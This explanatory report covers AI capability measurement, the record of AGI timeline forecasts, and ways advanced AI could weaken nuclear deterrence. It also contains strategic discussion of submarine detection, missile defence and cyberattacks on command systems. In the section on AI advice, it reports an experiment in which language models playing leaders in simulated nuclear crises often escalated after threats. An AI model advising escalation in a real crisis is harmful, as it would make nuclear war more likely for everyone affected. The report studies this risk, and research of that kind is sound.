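METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI's abilities that does not depend on a company's internal data. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model is expected to succeed 50% of the time, or sometimes 80%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on software and research tasks of different lengths.

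The figures for how long tasks take people are a weak point. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Changing the set also changed the recent trend. For models released since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 109 days with the old set and every 89 days with the new one, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Four more doublings would take about a year at the fastest of these rates and more than two years at the slowest.

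AI progress gets harder to measure as models approach the top of the range of test tasks, because METR can't tell how far a model's ability extends unless it fails some tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee argues that with an interval that wide, nobody can tell whether the jump from earlier models was a real acceleration or a statistical accident.

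Witkin raises a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*. All the tasks are scored automatically by computer, none involves working with other people or AI agents, and few require the model to manage scarce resources or penalise it for mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people, drawn largely from its own contacts. He goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the graph, since every generation of models has taken the same kind of test and the later ones do far better. But his objection does apply to any attempt to convert a time horizon in hours into the share of real research that AI could take over.

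METR has tried to answer such criticisms. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new tests of public models. The tests add tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

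Reinforcement learning probably explains some of this unevenness. A company can automatically reward a model for writing code that runs or a proof that passes a checker, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

The two METR reports are more consistent than they seem. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, who supply the judgement that the models lack. AI can double a company's pace this way. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to work without human help, so the forecasts for 2027 will come true only if the models' judgement also improves quickly. The new tests covered only public models, and Anthropic's unreleased ones may already have better judgement.

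### Results on real work

Data from inside OpenAI show the same unevenness. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered a great deal:

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
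| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The article also reports that the agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. OpenAI can show that its researchers are more active, but this does not prove that science is moving faster.

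Naam uses the same kind of data to argue against the short forecasts. He calculates that on real tasks, AI succeeds 80% of the time only when the work would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark would make these limits 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

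Part of this gap arises because METR bases its human task times on a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast, and OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own work. If they are ten times as fast, the gap at OpenAI falls from 33-fold to about threefold. At one doubling every four months, that shortens the implied delay from 20 months to around seven.

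The 80% figure is also incomplete, because many failures have little to do with task length. If agents faced the same risk of failure in every minute of work, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 80% on tasks of about 50 minutes. The actual figure is 16 minutes, so agents fail short tasks more often than their record on long ones suggests. Based on the table above, one likely reason is that some kinds of work are hard for them at any length.

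Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's 80% horizon has been growing much more slowly than METR's trend. At lower success rates the growth looks faster. OpenAI's agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often in October than they did two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months. AI seems to be getting better at hard tasks faster than it is becoming reliable on easy ones. That helps a company whose researchers can check the results and discard the failures, but the slow gain in reliability is a serious obstacle to leaving the research to AI.

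None of this refutes METR's finding about Anthropic, because Naam's data come from other companies. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has published nothing as detailed, and he calls its redactions irresponsible. Anthropic may have better models or better ways of using them. Or the three companies may be in much the same position, and AECI may exaggerate Anthropic's progress.

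### Evidence to look for in 2027

Several measurements over the next year could shift the balance:

| Measurement | Result that would favour the near dates | Result that would favour later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace on its own index | It rises well above twice the old rate | It falls back towards the rate before October 2025 |
| Comparable data from other companies | They show a similar acceleration | They show little, which would suggest that Anthropic was catching up |
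| METR's test of AI-designed evaluations | METR staff find many of them useful | They still find few or none |
| OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks | Agents complete more than half, including the kinds of work they do worst now | The rate stalls, or rises only for routine work |
| NanoGPT speedrun or a similar contest | AI gives better value than people at budgets far above $3,300 | AI still finds only small gains before people become cheaper |

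Anthropic's pace is the most direct test of the loop. A steady twofold pace would be ambiguous, because new ideas get harder to find and AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The analysis would be most useful if it separated AI's contribution from that of staff, data and experiments, and gave monthly figures.

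A common measure across companies would help settle whether Anthropic is unusual. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published data on how its models' perplexity has improved during pretraining, the first stage of training, and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, so lower is better. If every company used the same text, it would be harder for one to exaggerate its progress with this measure than with tasks it chose itself. But perplexity during pretraining would miss most of what models later learn from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

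Some of these answers should come in early 2027. If success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks keeps rising by about three percentage points a month, it will pass 50% around March 2027. The AI Futures Project's filtered model gives a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. If Anthropic still depends on its human researchers that summer, that will be evidence against the model, though not yet against the project's broader forecast for 2027.

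## How well past forecasts have held up

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and nearly all the predictions whose dates have passed were wrong. That record may make forecasters look worse than they are, because it leaves out later dates, such as 2090, that can't be judged yet. A planner deciding whether to trust today's forecasts can learn more from how forecasters have changed their minds and how well they did on shorter-term questions that now have answers.

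### Predictions made between 1950 and 2012

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of early AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for AI roughly as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

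The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years, but many people expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they made their predictions. By Armstrong and Sotala's count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A common explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove the researcher wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives.

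In "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala argued that experts were bound to predict AI badly. People develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody predicting AI decades ahead gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. A forecast of how many chips a company will have in 2028 depends mostly on steady work, while a forecast of when AI will have good research judgement may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

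Fourteen years is just short of the 16-to-25-year range but within the 10-to-25-year range that Armstrong used in a later count. Both ranges describe predictions of human-level AI, and whoever first gave fourteen years for godlike AI presumably expected human-level AI sooner. The estimate could also be older, since a prediction made in 2020 of godlike AI in 2040 would have been a twenty-year forecast. The estimate's resemblance to past predictions is therefore weak evidence against 2040.

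Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and amateurs rested on a spreadsheet mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column they read as "expert or not" recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. The 62 "expert" entries were those that relied on expert authority without further argument. Five people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, so their study can't be used to judge whether experts predict AI better than amateurs do.

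Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 36% overall. In the original count, 36% had fallen in the narrower range of 16 to 25 years, so the cluster around twenty years now looks looser, although the two counts may use slightly different versions of the data.

Public predictions are probably biased toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. When AI Impacts roughly compared surveys with public statements by similar groups, the surveys gave dates up to two decades later. Donald Michie's survey of 63 researchers, published in 1973, also gave later dates than the handful of early public statements in Wang and Potter's collection,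 according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Researchers as a group were apparently never as overconfident as the famous failed predictions suggest.

How Armstrong interpreted vague statements made less difference. His midpoint rule turns "within about 100 years" into a prediction of 50 years, which is probably not what the speaker meant. AI Impacts (2015) tried two other interpretations, and the median date in the collection moved from 2030 to 2033 or 2037.

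### How survey dates moved, and how wording moves them

The AI Impacts surveys have asked about the same milestone four times. Portfolio lists the median dates for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey round | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved earlier with each survey round, and the largest shift came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two rounds, so respondents were probably reacting to what they had seen AI do.

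The date depends heavily on the question. In the 2023 round, the date for every task was 2047 and the date for every occupation was 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap shrank to 56 years in 2024, still four times the fourteen-year estimate. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of employers, laws and customers who prefer a human, while "task" makes them think only of what a machine can do. But the survey asked about what is feasible, so those obstacles should not have counted.

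Forecasts for the same milestone differ depending on how the survey question is worded. Researchers can ask how many years it will take for the chance of arrival to reach 50%, or they can name a number of years and ask for the chance of arrival by then. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the first format gave a combined forecast of 29 years and the second gave 46. A planner who saw only one set of answers would have read either 2051 or 2068, while the published median was 2059.

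This 17-year difference due to wording is as large as the change in the median between 2022 and 2024. That change is still meaningful if AI Impacts asks the same questions in the same proportions each time, because the wording then affects every round similarly. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened than that any particular date is right.

### One team's revisions

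The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons when it changes its forecast dates. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's views back several years. In the table below, AGI means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The last row is calculated, because in April 2026 the project said only that its medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

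| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's largest changes came before the period in the table. His answers on Metaculus in 2018 imply a median of about 2070, and by November 2020 he gave even odds that humanity would pass a "point of no return" by 2030. Lifland took longer to reach similar dates. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI were biased towards them. In July 2022 he moved his median ten years earlier after finding that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

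Many readers took the title of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Over the following nine months, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median about two and a half years later because he thought events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved his about three and a half years later after correcting errors in the forecasting model and taking account of METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers.

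Press coverage made the change look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, moving autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The project objected that articles like this one compared its old most likely year with its new medians. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo results based on Lifland's settings, which the project's website displayed by default. A planner who followed the news would have concluded that the forecasters had largely abandoned their position, although they still expected AGI within five to nine years.

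By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved a similar amount, to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR had published a faster trend for its time horizon, and newly tested models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. On a steady trend that doubles every four months, that change alone would move the date about six months earlier. So perhaps a third of his revision came from changing his view of what an Automated Coder requires, and the rest from measurements of how fast AI was improving.

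The November revision followed a much bigger surprise, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. Suppose a planner had been 80% confident in the August model and 20% confident in a faster one that put the chance of such a speed-up at 30%. If the 1.7 figure is right, her confidence in the August model should drop to about 35%. If the true figure is nearer 1.2, the low end of the range that METR's estimates imply, the surprise was much smaller.

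### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has also compared its AI 2027 scenario with what happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimates how fast reality has moved relative to the scenario, so a pace of 50% means events are taking twice as long. In early 2026 it put the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

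Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives an overall figure of 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category. At a 65% pace, the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. When the project repeated the exercise in August, it estimated a pace of 70 to 90%.

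The scenario's most important measure, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, has been the hardest to grade. *AI 2027* put the speed-up at 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. Early grading found it well behind schedule, which the blog Second Thoughts treated as a serious weakness. A member of the project replied that the low score came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, and less from slow growth since then. By November the project thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress may really have jumped, but planners shouldn't rely solely on a measure that went from far behind schedule to ahead of it within a year, largely because of new estimates.

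The scenario did worse on politics than on technology. In it, the Chinese government has combined its companies' AI work into a national effort by mid-2026, but the project has seen no sign of this. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the actual lead in early 2026 was two months at most. A defence ministry that uses a scenario's technical dates should therefore make its own assumptions about what governments and competitors will do.

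### Forecasts that have come due

Short-range forecasts are a fairer test because everyone can see the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and interested in AI risk, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
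|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
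| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for research problems and mathematics were almost exactly right, though OpenAI helped some respondents by announcing its o3 model during the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold and underestimated revenue by nearly half. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents who explained their reasoning had assumed it would double or triple. Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own answers in Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

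For security planners, the forecasts about dangerous abilities matter most, and several were too low. Respondents underestimated the security competition score by 20 percentage points, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores. OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help people with little training.

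The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did less well on benchmarks than the volunteers in the 2025 survey. By May 2026, METR had already measured nearly the time horizon that the experts expected for the end of the year. The volunteers may have done better because they followed the field more closely, though people who already expect rapid progress will also look good in a year when progress is rapid.

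Accurate one-year forecasts are weak evidence that someone is right about superintelligence. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 made no better one-year forecasts than people who expected it later. Both groups could extend a benchmark trend for twelve months. They disagree about how much benchmark scores indicate about real research, and the survey did not test that.

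On Metaculus, the forecast date for an AI milestone moved later even while AI improved. Between mid-March and late July 2026, the site's median for the first general AI system moved from September to October 2032, although METR had measured a large advance by Anthropic's Mythos in May. A forecaster who gives the milestone the same chance of arriving every year, and learns nothing new, will move her median four months later if four months pass without it. The one-month slip is therefore compatible with slightly more optimism about AI, though it still looks like a weak response to the strong results that spring.

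### Whether frequent revision is a bad sign

One can read this history as evidence that the forecasts contain little information. In about a year and a half, the AI Futures Project moved its dates several years later and then several years earlier. Its best model also gave a very low probability to something the group soon believed had happened. A planner who had rewritten a submarine programme after each update would have wasted a lot of money.

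The revisions may also be a reasonable response to evidence, since forecasters should change their dates when they learn something relevant. But if a forecaster is using all the evidence, her revisions should not be predictable. The probability she gives to AGI by 2040, for example, should on average neither rise nor fall at the next update. If an observer can expect it to rise, she should have raised it already.

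By that test, forecasters updated too slowly before 2025. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, and the AI Impacts median has moved earlier in every round. Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, which is more consistent with following the evidence. It moved them later during a year when progress was slower than in the scenario, and earlier when coding agents improved faster than it had expected.

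Some of the movement in forecasts was still noise. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes large swings in mood through 2025 and early 2026, while AI itself had "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month". Forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August 2025 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which was moving its own dates later at about the same time. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) cites the absence of unusually fast progress that year. When several people in this circle change their dates together, that may be little more evidence than a change by one person.

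Redwood Research later found that it had underestimated the length of software tasks AI could handle when the results were cheap and easy to check. It had expected these tasks to be about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the ratio at about 20 and did not rule out more than 100. Such an admission makes a forecaster more useful because readers can see which assumption failed and check whether other forecasts share it.

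The evidence favours the second reading, with a large allowance for error. Forecasters respond to what AI can do, and they have predicted many measurable abilities reasonably well a year ahead. But their dates for AGI have moved by three years or more within a single year, so plans should give little weight to the difference between a median of 2029 and one of 2032. The fourteen-year estimate has no such history, and nobody knows whether its author would have changed it after the events of 2026. The date it implies will also move a year later every year if people keep repeating "fourteen years" without saying when the count began.

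## Could advanced AI undermine nuclear deterrence, and how soon?

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence before anyone builds a superintelligence, but taking away a large nuclear power's ability to retaliate would be far harder. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to take away that ability in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay (reprinted by the Bulgarian site Fakti as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*). An attacker could destroy the other side's weapons before they launch, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Even without these, AI could make nuclear war more likely by giving leaders bad advice or less time to think.

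An attacker could combine these methods. Suppose a country has 500 warheads. A first strike that destroys 95% of them leaves 25, and a missile defence that stops 90% of those lets two or three through. Experts disagree about whether that would count as success. Most academics think that even a few surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, as Winter-Levy explained in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. On the academic view, AI would undermine deterrence only if it made a first strike nearly perfect, but under damage limitation, smaller improvements could also weaken it.

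### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of most arsenals to destroy. Seawater blocks radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Modern ones make very little noise. An attacker would need to search tens of millions of square miles and find every submarine at about the same time, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

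AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large fleet of radar satellites could find moving submarines. Other satellites could find stationary ones down to about 200 metres using lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, and underwater drones would then follow the submarines. But radar reveals wakes only in certain conditions and lidar needs clear weather, so a submarine moving slowly under cloud might escape both.

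An attacker would need to find every submarine. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only 60%. At 99% each, it is 90%. These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently, but in practice a single countermeasure could hide the whole fleet or a single unnoticed flaw could expose it.

A country can protect its submarines by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its boats in guarded waters near home. Better versions of current tools might let a navy track some submarines some of the time, as the US Navy did with noisier Soviet boats between the 1960s and the 1980s. Tracking all of them continuously probably requires a new kind of sensor or an enormous number of existing ones. Superintelligence might make either possible sooner, but someone would still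 have to build and deploy the sensors.

### A century of undersea sensing in ten years

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have made 100 years of progress at the earlier pace, reaching the level it would otherwise have reached in 2130.

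According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the US Navy began building the first of twelve Columbia-class submarines in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to rely on the class until late this century. Pruet and colleagues calculate that the science of 2040 would be fifty years beyond the science expected at the end of the class's planned life, which implies an end date of about 2080. In 2040, the twelfth submarine would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

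The tenfold figure is only an illustration, so it helps to see how much depends on it:

| Speed-up from 2030 | State of the art in 2040, by the date it would normally arrive | When sensing reaches the level normally expected in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2130 | 2035 |
| 5-fold | 2080 | 2040 |
| 3-fold | 2060 | About 2047 |
| 2-fold | 2050 | 2055 |
| 1.5-fold | 2045 | About 2063 |

Even if progress in sensing only doubled in speed, the Columbia class would face the sensors of 2080 in 2055, with 25 years left to serve. A gradual start would still bring a large advance. If the pace rose steadily from no speed-up in 2030 to tenfold in 2040, it would average 5.5-fold and bring sensing to the level of 2085 by 2040.

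A tenfold speed-up is nevertheless a very strong assumption, because AI would have to eliminate nine-tenths of the time research takes. If building sensors and testing them at sea takes 30% of the time and AI can't shorten that part, the largest possible speed-up is 3.3-fold. METR estimates a speed-up of about twofold at Anthropic, where most experiments run on computers. Tenfold progress in undersea sensing by 2030 would probably require something close to superintelligence, as well as robots or a very large workforce to do the physical work.

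Experts disagree widely about AI's value to science. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, also a tenfold speed-up. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer. The OpenAI team thinks the case that AI speeds up science is getting stronger but admits that hardly anyone has measured the effect.

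A century of research also might not make submarines easy to find. Better superconductors could make magnetic detectors far more sensitive, but nobody has confirmed an AI-led breakthrough in them. AI would also help the people who hide submarines as well as those who look for them. A navy can't easily replace a hull, but it can change its patrol routes, decoys and communications. Even modest changes to warheads usually take about ten years, so the example is most useful as a warning about lead time. A modification begun in 2030 would enter service around 2040. By then, sensing would have advanced by a century if research went ten times faster, or by twenty years if it went twice as fast.

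### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also protect their missiles by driving them around on large trucks. The attacker has to find each launcher and hit it before it moves away. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) estimated that with a ten-minute flight, covering one launcher would take three of the large W88 warheads on US Trident missiles, or five of the smaller W76. At three each, 100 launchers would take 300 warheads.

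AI can reduce those numbers by narrowing down where a launcher might be, but the launcher can still move while the attacking missile is in flight. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 5 kilometres in ten minutes, so on open ground it could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres. At twice the speed, the area is four times as large. Geist and Lohn found that one or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if the attacker fired them from close by, and that conventional weapons might work from very short range. But the defender would probably notice such weapons gathering near its borders.

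Finding launchers depends more on improving existing tools than on superintelligence. Spy satellites and aircraft probably collect far more images than analysts can study, and AI is already good at tasks like recognising a truck in a picture. But a country can use simple countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers, moving its real ones at night, and sending fewer radio messages. In a war it could also attack the satellites.

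### Missile defence

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a missile defence has to detect the launch, track objects moving at around 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads. AI could fairly soon help defences track these objects and pick out the decoys. But attackers can add more missiles and decoys, and they control much of the data a defence would have to learn from. For example, Russia and China could put misleading objects in their own missile tests to confuse an AI trained on data from those tests.

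Cost is the main obstacle to missile defense. Winter-Levy cited an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a US system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. That might make it affordable to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States gave up after the 1980s because of the cost.

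A tenfold cut in the cost of interceptors might not be enough, based on Pimpale's figures. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so a tenfold cut would only make their costs equal. The advantage he describes, with interceptors at $100,000, requires a hundredfold cut.

Even the tenfold cut would require AI to reduce the cost of physical production. Pimpale cites two rocket companies that spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51% mainly on making and launching rockets. If AI eliminated the first two costs, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of that cut is plausible, since a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000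 while its parts cost a few thousand. But a nationwide missile defence that changes the nuclear balance probably needs a very advanced AI and several years of construction.

A perfect defence against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could approach a port underwater, and a desperate government might try to smuggle a weapon into the defended country.

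### Attacks on command and communications

An attacker that could block the order to retaliate might not have to find every missile. The US system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, aircraft and command bunkers. AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts, damage satellites or break into computer networks.

Current AI could do the most to undermine deterrence through cyberattacks. Models can already find serious, unknown software flaws, and armed forces are replacing some old wired equipment with digital systems that may be easier to hack. But an attacker would need access to several well-guarded networks at once. Testing the attack on the real target would risk discovery, and a discovered intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear war.

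States also prepare for the loss of their leaders. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to local commanders if headquarters stopped responding. A cyberattack therefore seems more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. Even an hour's delay could help an attacker who was also hunting submarines and mobile launchers.

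### AI advice and decision time

AI can make a crisis more dangerous without weakening anyone's weapons, and the AI tools that could do this already exist. If both sides use AI to fight a conventional war faster, a government may fear losing its forces or leaders before it can decide what to do. It might then prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch on their own. Both measures leave less time to discover a mistake.

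In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) warns that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to recognize a similar malfunction. The makers of an AI warning system would have to train it on simulations, because there are no real nuclear attacks it could learn from.

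A very accurate warning system can still be wrong most times it sounds an alarm. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a real attack in any given hour is 1 in 100,000, and that the system gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. Even if it never misses an attack, only about one alarm in eleven is real. Leaders with only five minutes to respond might not recognise that an alarm is probably false, because they would have little time to check other evidence.

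Recent experiments give some reason to distrust current models as advisers. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude, play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The opponent backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and often escalated in response. This shows that a model can discuss deterrence fluently and still choose actions that make war more likely. But the models were playing a game with nothing real at stake, so the result doesn't show what an AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis.

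Many governments say a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what it means. A president might make the decision personally while relying on an AI system to identify the attack and list possible responses.

AI could also make these decisions safer. More reliable warning systems would cause fewer false alarms, and researchers could use simulations in peacetime to find dangerous plans, as RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* recommends. Horowitz expects the greatest danger soon after a new system enters service, when people trust it too much. He also argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI. A state that thinks rivals can find its submarines will be more tempted to automate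 its warning system before the technology is ready.

### What RAND's experts expected by 2040

Geist and Lohn's study is one of the few to examine AI and nuclear stability with a fixed date in mind. RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, including AI researchers, nuclear specialists and government officials. The first group worked from political scenarios because the organisers thought world politics up to 2040 was easier to predict than AI. The scenarios were:

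- Russia gains a large advantage over the United States in long-range nuclear weapons by the early 2030s.
- China builds as many nuclear weapons as the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean government attacks South Korea, Japan and China.

The second workshop discussed whether AI could find an enemy's missile launchers and whether it should advise leaders. A group made up mainly of nuclear experts thought AI could find the launchers. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because small, deliberate changes to the input can fool most machine-learning systems. The third workshop asked policymakers how they would respond. Participants broadly agreed that AI could seriously upset nuclear stability by 2040, but they did not agree on how.

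Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three groups, which also differed on superintelligence:

| Group | Main view of AI and nuclear weapons | View of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Complacents | The hardest tasks, such as finding every launcher, will defeat even advanced AI | Unlikely to exist, but probably safer than humans if it did |
| Alarmists | AI will threaten nuclear forces, or fail when leaders rely on it | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
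| Subversionists | An enemy can trick or corrupt AI, which may help or harm stability | Able to resist both trickery and human control |

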